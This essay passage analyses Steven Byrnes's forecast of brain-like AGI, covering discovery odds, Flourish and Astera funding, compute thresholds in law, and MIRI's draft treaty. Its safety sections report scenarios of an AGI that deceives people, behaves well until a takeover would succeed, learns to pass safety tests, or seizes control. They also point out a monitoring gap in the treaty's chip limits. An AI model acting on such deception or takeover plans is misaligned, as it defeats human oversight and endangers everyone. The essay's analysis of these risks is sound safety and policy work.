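Byrnes says nobody can confidently rule out a wait until 2050, because simple ideas sometimes take a very long time to find. He explains past failures the same way, which is hard to reconcile with the word "probably". If "probably" means an 80 per cent chance of discovery within 25 years, then at a constant rate the chance per decade is about 47 per cent, because 0.53 to the power 2.5 is about 0.2. If it had been that high in each of the past four decades, the chance of four failures in a row would have been only 8 per cent (0.53⁴). So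 Byrnes has to assume that the next few decades are much more promising than the last few.

Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb Scott Alexander used to estimate the wait for a successor to LLMs, gives a forecast based only on history. The table applies it to Byrnes's range, counting from 2026.

| Last discovery of the same size | Within 5 years | 5 to 25 years | More than 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers and LLMs (2017) | 36% | 38% | 26% |
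| Modern deep learning (2010) | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 8% | 22% | 70% |

Every row gives Byrnes's range a probability below 50%. If the cortical algorithm is as different from current methods as he thinks, the bottom row applies, and its most likely outcome is a wait of more than 25 years. The rule is very crude and doesn't account for who is working on the problem or what tools they have. But it puts the burden on Byrnes, and anyone who shares his dates, to explain what has changed.

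### Flourish and the wiring maps

The search for the algorithm now has more funding. Flourish, a start-up founded in 2025, has raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026). About a fifth of the money came from Bezos, the founder of Amazon. The start-up's founders include Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who created Internet Explorer at Microsoft and later sold a brain-computer interface company to Meta. They are looking for what *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (Tech Times, 2026) describes as the brain's "core algorithm", which they want to use in a system named Cortex AI.

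Flourish plans to map neurons and their connections in its own laboratory, using electron microscopes and paying particular attention to cortical columns. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years, by mid-2031, which would be consistent with the early part of Byrnes's range.

But its pitch is mostly about energy. The company says that a data-centre graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain to process information, and that Cortex AI should run on 20 to 50 watts. The brain saves energy partly because most of its neurons are silent at any moment and because it stores and processes information in the same place. Engineers could copy both features in a chip and run an ordinary neural network on it, so Flourish could hit its power target and make its investors rich without finding out how the cortex learns. Flourish also plans a model optimised for continuous learning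 (Hoodline, 2026), which is closer to what the forecast is about. Tech Times notes that the company has not yet shown a working system to match its ambitions.

The closest thing to a result is a paper from before the funding news, *Biological Processing Units* (2025). Hoodline lists Jacob and Joshua Vogelstein, who both worked on it, among Flourish's founders. Yu, Qin and colleagues turned the complete wiring diagram of a fruit-fly larva's brain into an artificial network and tested it on small images and chess. Enlarging the network along the lines of the original wiring improved its performance on the images. But the connections copied from the fly stayed fixed, so the experiment tests whether evolved wiring is useful, not how a brain changes its wiring as it learns. If anything, good results from fixed wiring would support the view that animals inherit much of their ability.

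Maps of the brain's wiring have improved a great deal since 1979, when Francis Crick gave a complete map of a cubic millimetre of brain as an example of the impossible. In 2025, more than 150 people finished such a map of mouse visual cortex, along with recordings of the neurons' electrical activity, according to the Allen Institute's *Attempting the impossible*. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of a male fruit fly's entire brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far.

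A map of one cubic millimetre, a tiny part of a human cortex, might be enough to find the algorithm if the cortex is uniform. That is roughly the size of one column in Hawkins's theory, and every column would run the same algorithm. But a map shows only which neurons connect at one moment, not how those connections change, which is what a learning rule describes. Biologists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, and they still can't work out most of its behaviour from it. Researchers could learn more by comparing maps of animals that had different experiences, but each animal can be mapped only once, after its death.

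### Astera

The largest public commitment comes from the Astera Institute, a nonprofit that the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb co-founded in 2020. In December 2025, Astera (2025) promised more than $600 million over ten years for a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, known for working out how neurons represent faces. In February 2026 it hired Dileep George, the co-founder of Vicarious, to run its AGI research. McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, put the support for that work at over $1 billion in the coming decade. Across the two programmes, Astera plans to spend more than six times the roughly $250 million that Vicarious raised in total.

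Tsao's team thinks the brain builds its picture of the world by combining basic units according to rules, much as people combine words by grammar. The researchers will first record from large numbers of neurons while animals see and do many different things, and try to infer the units and rules. Then they will write a pattern of activity into the brain and check whether it produces the perception they predicted. This is a far stricter test than most theories of the cortex have faced, because if the researchers have the units or rules wrong, the pattern should produce the wrong perception or none.

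But even if researchers decoded everything an adult brain represents, they might still not know the algorithm by which it learned those representations, much as someone could read all the weights of a finished LLM without working out how its developers trained it. George's division is closer to the forecast's target, since it works on learning continuously, on finding which of many earlier actions led to a reward, and on memory organised in levels. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, who came with George from DeepMind, leads work on models of the world for long-range planning.

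Astera says a lack of technology held neuroscience back for decades, but that this barrier has "largely fallen" thanks to tools that record from and stimulate many neurons at once. It also admits that nobody yet understands the brain's basic computational principles. Byrnes thinks neuroscientists have already described the brain in enormous detail, and that progress towards AGI depends on researchers who play with toy models and publish their papers and code online. If he is right, more microscopes and recordings will do little to speed up the discovery, which is as likely to come from someone without a laboratory as from someone with one.

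I don't think either side has shown where the bottleneck is. Better recordings would help researchers choose among the field's dozens of existing theories, but they would help much less if nobody has yet thought of the right one.

The Thousand Brains Project continues Numenta's work with a small team. Other groups are less tied to the cortex, and investors have put billions of dollars into research companies with no obvious plan for a product, such as Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded, and Jeff Bezos's Project Prometheus.

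### What could move the date

In giving his range, Byrnes assumes that LLMs will help as ordinary research tools do. If they can do much of the search for the algorithm themselves, the discovery could come sooner.

Forecasts of AGI in general don't help much in estimating when the algorithm might be found. Byrnes guesses that more than 95 per cent of the people working on AI safety and governance expect LLMs to lead continuously to superintelligence, so their forecasts are mostly about LLMs. These forecasts do set an upper limit, because someone who gives AGI of any kind a 10 per cent chance by 2031 can't consistently give brain-like AGI a higher one. But a 90 per cent chance of AGI by 2031 leaves the chance of brain-like AGI by then almost unconstrained.

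The new programmes will provide some evidence. Flourish's five years end in 2031 and Astera's commitments run until about 2036. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that a compact algorithm exists, and who accepts the 47 per cent chance of finding it per decade, should still be about 68 per cent sure if everyone has failed by 2036. That is a small drop for a search costing two billion dollars, and it should probably be smaller still because the attempts overlap. Astera is the third organisation at which George has looked for the brain's principles, after Numenta and Vicarious, and Flourish is studying the cortical columns that Hawkins made famous.

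## What the forecast would mean for safety preparation

Byrnes expects the first superintelligent brain-like AGI to be dangerous by default, whoever builds it. He thinks that unless somebody makes a conceptual breakthrough first, it will deceive people and won't care whether they live or die. Many safety researchers worry about alignment, the work of giving an AI motives that people can safely live with, but most of their plans assume that dangerous AI will develop gradually out of today's LLMs, in public view. If the forecast is right, much of that planning is for the wrong scenario.

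### Preparing while the method looks irrelevant

Engineers usually make a product safe by releasing it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects no release of brain-like AGI before it reaches superintelligence, so he thinks researchers must work out alignment and test plans while the method is still good only for toy demonstrations, or earlier. Laboratory tests would also be less reliable than they are for LLMs, because a system that keeps learning might fail a hacking test and work out how to pass it a few days later.

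Byrnes expects little help from AI in solving alignment. An early brain-like system with the wrong motives would have no reason to solve the problem and might only try to impress its makers, and people have often been impressed by mistaken ideas about alignment. He also thinks that by the time such a system could contribute to alignment research, it would find it much easier to invent superintelligence, because its makers would be nearly there already. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, similarly think that early AGIs in general may be neither trustworthy enough nor clever enough to solve alignment quickly.

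LLMs could help before then, and Byrnes welcomes this but expects them to remain ordinary research tools. They do best in fields like mathematics, where a computer can check their proofs, but nobody has a program that checks whether an alignment plan is right. LLMs will probably be most useful for the parts of safety work that people can test, such as looking for flaws in the software meant to contain a new system.

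Developers could also choose to go slowly. If one group were far ahead and kept its algorithm secret, it could use its lead for testing. Byrnes thinks this would realistically gain months rather than years.

One objection is that nobody can make a system safe before knowing how it works. Byrnes answers that researchers can already study the brain, which runs the algorithm they are worried about. That answer depends on his neuroscience. In *Conclusion* (2026), the last post of his introductory series, he says that readers should throw out the rest of the series if his claims about the brain are wrong, and that he knows of no careful written analysis of those claims. He gives the task of writing one three stars out of five, partly because he is confident of the result. It deserves a higher rating, since nearly everything else he recommends depends on those claims being right.

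### Reward functions and social instincts

Programmers would write the part of a brain-like AGI's code that sets what counts as good and bad for it, much as genes make food good and pain bad for animals. Machine learning researchers call this the reward function. Byrnes's *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* argues that the wrong reward function would produce an AGI indifferent to human welfare, and that nobody knows what the right one is. Even a harmless-looking drive such as curiosity can go wrong, because a system that wanted only to satisfy it might seek control over people so that they could never leave it with nothing interesting to do.

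One approach is to teach the system a concept such as "being helpful" from examples and reward it whenever it acts on the concept. This works until the system meets a case unlike the examples. Byrnes's example is arguing a believer out of a false religion, which fits some of what people mean by "helpful" but not all of it. He has no good idea how to make a system settle such cases in a way that people would endorse.

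LLMs mostly follow instructions in a common-sense way, which can make getting AI to do so look like a solved problem. Byrnes attributes this behaviour to LLMs having learned by imitating people, which a brain-like system would not have done. If developers added a great deal of imitation, as Greenblatt expects, the system might pick up some of this good behaviour. Byrnes thinks imitation would also make it harder for the system to work out things that people don't know, so developers who wanted the most capable system would be tempted to leave it out.

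His own research is on human social instincts, which he rates five stars. Most people care about at least some others, and he thinks this ultimately comes from fairly simple circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. By his account, neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on how the brain learns from reward but practically none on what exactly it finds rewarding. They haven't needed to, because experiments on learning only require knowing that rats like cheese and dislike electric shocks.

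So far he has proposed two social drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes other people's feelings matter to a person, and "Approval Reward" makes their opinions matter. He uses the first to explain dehumanisation as well as compassion, and the second to explain status-seeking as well as the enforcement of norms. There is good reason not to copy human instincts into a machine wholesale, since these drives can cause harm and people who have them have still done terrible things to each other. With a theory of how the instincts work, programmers would at least know which parts to keep.

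This work could also speed up AGI. If the *Asterisk* essayist is right that the main thing AI now lacks is the brain's training signals, then the dangerous knowledge is about the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes studies social instincts, which he can argue intelligence doesn't need, but it may be hard to study them without also learning how the brainstem directs a baby's attention and curiosity.

Byrnes gives three stars to a secure sandbox, a sealed computing environment where a young AGI can learn without reaching the internet. The sandbox would have to contain something like an infant until its motives had settled, not a superintelligence. It would also have to be convenient enough that programmers with little interest in security would use it, and he suspects that existing tools fall short of this.

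All this is cheap by the standards of the field. He cites an estimate that the world spends about $150 million a year on AGI safety. He thinks well under 1 per cent of that, or less than $1.5 million, goes to technical alignment work that isn't about LLMs. Astera alone plans to spend about $160 million a year on neuroscience and brain-inspired AGI.

### What the law would catch

Governments mostly identify dangerous AI by the amount of computation used to train it. The earlier estimates put one human lifetime of learning at 10²³ FLOP or less, and Byrnes expects about 2 × 10²² FLOP. The table compares both figures with the thresholds in force in December 2026 and with a treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded.

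| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Compared with 10²³ | Compared with 2 × 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft: training needs approval and monitoring | 10²² | one-tenth | half |
| EU guideline for a "general-purpose" model | 10²³ | equal | 5 times |
| MIRI's draft: all training banned | 10²⁴ | 10 times | 50 times |
| EU: presumed "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ | 100 times | 500 times |
| California: "frontier model" | 10²⁶ | 1,000 times | 5,000 times |

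In the EU, developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP have to test them for serious risks, report incidents and protect them from theft. A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, for models that can produce language, or images or video from text, brings mainly paperwork, such as technical documentation and a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. This year's amendments postponed deadlines for other kinds of AI system, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated this October.

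The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models. This would work better than a compute threshold for a small brain-like system, but officials would first have to know that the system existed. The duties apply to companies that place a model on the European market, which includes some internal use, such as running a service for customers. They would not yet apply to a team that was still testing its system.

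California's threshold counts later fine-tuning and trial-and-error training as well as the original run, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The duty to publish a safety framework applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), so a small team would be exempt on both counts. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be needed.

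AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, based on transparency and incident reports. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California doesn't require even large companies' models to pass a test before release.

So current law would not cover the system at all if the forecast is right about computing power, but it would work better if the forecast is wrong on that point alone. Greenblatt expects the first useful versions to run on the huge clusters built for LLMs. An inefficient first version trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more would cross the European threshold and reach or cross the Californian one, and its developers would probably be rich enough for the Californian duties to apply. Regulators would still need to ask what was running, because from outside, a data centre training a new kind of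 AI looks much like one training another LLM.

### A treaty that restricts research

The treaty by Scher and colleagues, which the United States and China would lead, comes much closer to covering the forecast. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²². It would also ban more than 10²³ FLOP of post-training, which is further training of a finished model. Owners would have to move any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips into a monitored facility. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), 16 such chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory has about that many.

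The treaty's limit on clusters leaves a gap in monitoring. Sixteen H100s running at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic would perform 2 × 10²² FLOP in about 15 days and 10²³ in 73. A team that did this without asking for approval would be breaking the treaty, but no inspector would be watching its chips. Byrnes expects researchers to use roughly ten chips.

Scher and colleagues recognize that limits on computation aren't enough, so they would restrict research too. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability about threefold a year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²³ in a little over four years, even without any insight from the cortex. A single invention can also arrive with little warning, and they cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2. They add that methods other than deep learning would probably need much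 less computation, and that the treaty "would not be robust to their success".

The draft would therefore let an international body monitor or prohibit work on training methods that greatly reduce the computation needed for general-purpose AI. A cortical learning algorithm fits that description almost exactly. The drafters cite as one precedent the American "born secret" doctrine, which has made some nuclear information classified from the moment somebody thinks of it. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to track through interviews and protected whistleblowers.

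Byrnes considers regulating people who "play with toy models" and post the results online so unlikely that it isn't worth discussing. He points out that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but it spread anyway and the restrictions were struck down as unconstitutional. Regulators would also have to watch neuroscientists, because the discovery could come from one who has never trained a large model. A government that believed the forecast might restrict such research anyway, but it would be asking many harmless researchers to stop because one of them might be about to succeed, and it could not easily tell which one.

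### Tens of thousands of actors

Byrnes thinks that once people know the method, tens of thousands of actors will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch, because anyone who can buy or rent ten H100s could do it. That includes universities, small companies, criminal groups and some rich hobbyists. Knowing where all the giant data centres are would then help only slightly. The estimate applies after the method spreads, so it doesn't mean that tens of thousands of groups might discover the method. If the first version needs a cluster costing billions of dollars, there might be ten actors able to train a superintelligence for several years.

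Byrnes thinks the hardware overhang already exists because of this same low requirement. His upper bound for one human brain is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and an H100 performs about ten times that, so ten million H100s could run 100 million AGIs at human speed. His critics' limit on memory speed would cut this to between 300,000 and 3 million. Either would be a large workforce to appear at once. Byrnes thinks an AI with so many copies would need very little preparation to do without people, whereas sceptics say an AI wouldn't kill off humanity because nobody would be left to run its power stations.

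Some hope that weaker, well-behaved AIs would first make the world safer by securing computers and taking the profitable opportunities that a dangerous AI might otherwise exploit. Byrnes replies that a much more capable system would find opportunities the weaker ones had missed. He thinks that even if AI went from ordinary to superintelligent in three or five steps, at least one step would be large enough for the newest system to overpower everything before it. His argument is convincing if each step takes months, but if each takes several years and many companies make it at about the same time, the newest system would have rivals almost as capable as itself.

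### Which research should come first

Byrnes rates research on the brain's learning algorithms at minus five stars. He doesn't oppose AGI altogether, but he wants people to learn how to give it safe motives before they learn how to build it. Astera and Flourish are instead funding research on how to build it first.

Hawkins thinks there is much less to worry about. In *A Thousand Brains*, he compares intelligence to a map, which can show the way to a place but on its own "has no goals or drives". He argues that designers would have to add dangerous motives deliberately, and could leave them out.

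Hawkins is right that a cortex on its own, like Monty, would not want anything, and Byrnes's own division of the brain implies the same. But people will want AGI to design factories and make discoveries, which takes planning and persistence, and Byrnes argues that a system does these things only if it wants a result. Hawkins also hopes that intelligent machines would turn to worthwhile aims such as solving the mysteries of the universe. Byrnes answers that such motives need a source too. If programmers permanently set the reward in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, to zero, it would act at random and would not develop generosity or a love of science. Researchers have found groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that drive parenting and others that drive aggression, so the "old brain" that Hawkins would leave out seems to supply good motives as well as bad ones.

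A company could still build a system that only models the world, and for some uses that would be safer. But it would face competitors whose systems could also act.

Dileep George has a more practical objection. He told an interviewer that AGI will develop gradually, that people will notice problems and deal with them as they come up, and that they can keep strong AI as a tool. Most technologies became safer this way, and detailed planning for a system that doesn't exist looks premature.

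Byrnes answers with the example of George's own career. George compares LLMs to airships and researchers like himself to the Wright brothers, whose aeroplanes were worse than airships until they were suddenly better. George's programs have beaten others on a few tests, yet politicians and the public have never heard of them. Progress can be gradual for decades and still leave very little time between when people notice and when the system is dangerous. Byrnes thinks this might be a couple of years, or no time at all.

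The problems may not grow gradually either. Officers planning a coup usually behave well until they expect to succeed, rather than trying a weak one first, and an AI that planned ahead might do the same. AI may also not remain a tool. Byrnes expects somebody to notice that an AGI able to run one company could run 100,000, and that person would have a strong financial incentive to let it.

George could still say that whoever understands the cortical algorithm will be best placed to make it safe. Byrnes strongly denies this because he thinks the motives come from elsewhere in the brain, but he goes too far. Two of his five-star projects are to control how an AGI extends its concepts to unfamiliar cases, and to prove what the entries in its model of the world mean. Both depend on how the cortex stores concepts, which is what George is trying to find out. Some of George's work would help both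 with alignment and with building the system.

Byrnes does not disclose what he thinks is missing from current theories, because he expects a public algorithm would start a race and leave no time for careful testing. But he accepts that secrecy would rule out public assessments of the risk and most alignment research by outsiders.

If ten equally good groups were searching independently and would take 20 years on average, the remaining nine would take about 22 years if one held back (20 × 10 ÷ 9). Two extra years would matter if alignment researchers used them well. Restraint by George's group would achieve much more if it is far ahead of the others, and almost nothing if the discovery is likely to come from somebody unknown.

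### Campaigns against LLMs

Most public campaigns for slowing down AI are about LLMs. Byrnes thinks researchers who want to replace LLMs can easily present themselves as allies of those campaigns. He thinks nearly everyone he considers dangerous already uses the language of safety, calling their methods more controllable, robust, adaptable or interpretable than LLMs. He believes most of them are sincere and expects them to persuade regulators.

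Limits on computation could have the same effect without misleading anybody. If governments capped training at 10²⁴ FLOP and did nothing else, an algorithm that needed much less would become far more valuable, and some of the people who now scale up LLMs would look for one. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research partly to prevent this, so a treaty that adopted only their limits on computation might bring brain-like AGI sooner.

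Byrnes himself gives campaigners a good reply in a footnote, and he has no answer to it. People have warned about AGI in general terms since Alan Turing, and hardly anyone listened until the warnings were about programs they could use. Campaigns about LLMs have also produced the only laws and institutions that governments could later extend to other kinds of AI. Campaigners could keep using LLMs as examples and still ask for rules that cover any system with dangerous abilities, however it was trained.

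### The cost of being wrong

Preparing for brain-like AGI doesn't require near certainty, just as people buy insurance without being certain they will need it. Some people would still wait for near certainty, which Byrnes calls a reversal of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward should decide what a person does. Even if brain-like AGI is 25 years away, governments plan that far ahead for the climate and for infrastructure.

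| | The forecast is true | The forecast is false |
|---|---|---|
| **People prepare** | Developers have a tested sandbox and a theory of which drives to write. They may still fail. | The world has spent perhaps $15 million a year and some researchers' time, and can reuse part of the work. |
| **People don't prepare** | Developers have weeks or months to solve alignment for a system that may already be cleverer than they are. Byrnes expects them to fail, and people to die out. | Nothing is lost. |

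The $15 million a year is ten times the current upper limit on this kind of research, and would come to $300 million over 20 years. Greenblatt gives about a 3 per cent chance to an extreme version of the forecast. If that version would kill all 8 billion people, and preparation had a 1 per cent chance of preventing this, the money would save 2.4 million lives on average, at $125 each. All of these inputs are guesses, but even if preparation were a hundred times less likely to work, the cost would be $12,500 a life, which most governments would consider cheap.

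That calculation applies only to the inexpensive steps. A ban on algorithm research would have far greater downsides if the forecast were false, because it would hold back useful AI and some neuroscience and require inspectors in thousands of laboratories. The case for a ban depends on how likely the forecast is, unless one wants to stop LLMs anyway, as Scher and colleagues do.

Several steps are worth taking whether or not anyone finds the cortical algorithm. Research on designing reward functions would help with LLMs, which developers now train with rewards too. People who work on controlling LLMs also want better sandboxes. Testing Byrnes's claims about the brain is ordinary neuroscience. Governments could, as Byrnes suggests, tell AI companies that working together on safety won't break competition law, which would cost almost nothing. They could also give officials the power to examine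 any system that shows striking general abilities, whatever resources its training used and whether or not its makers have released it. The European Commission already has part of that power, but someone would have to tell it which systems to examine.
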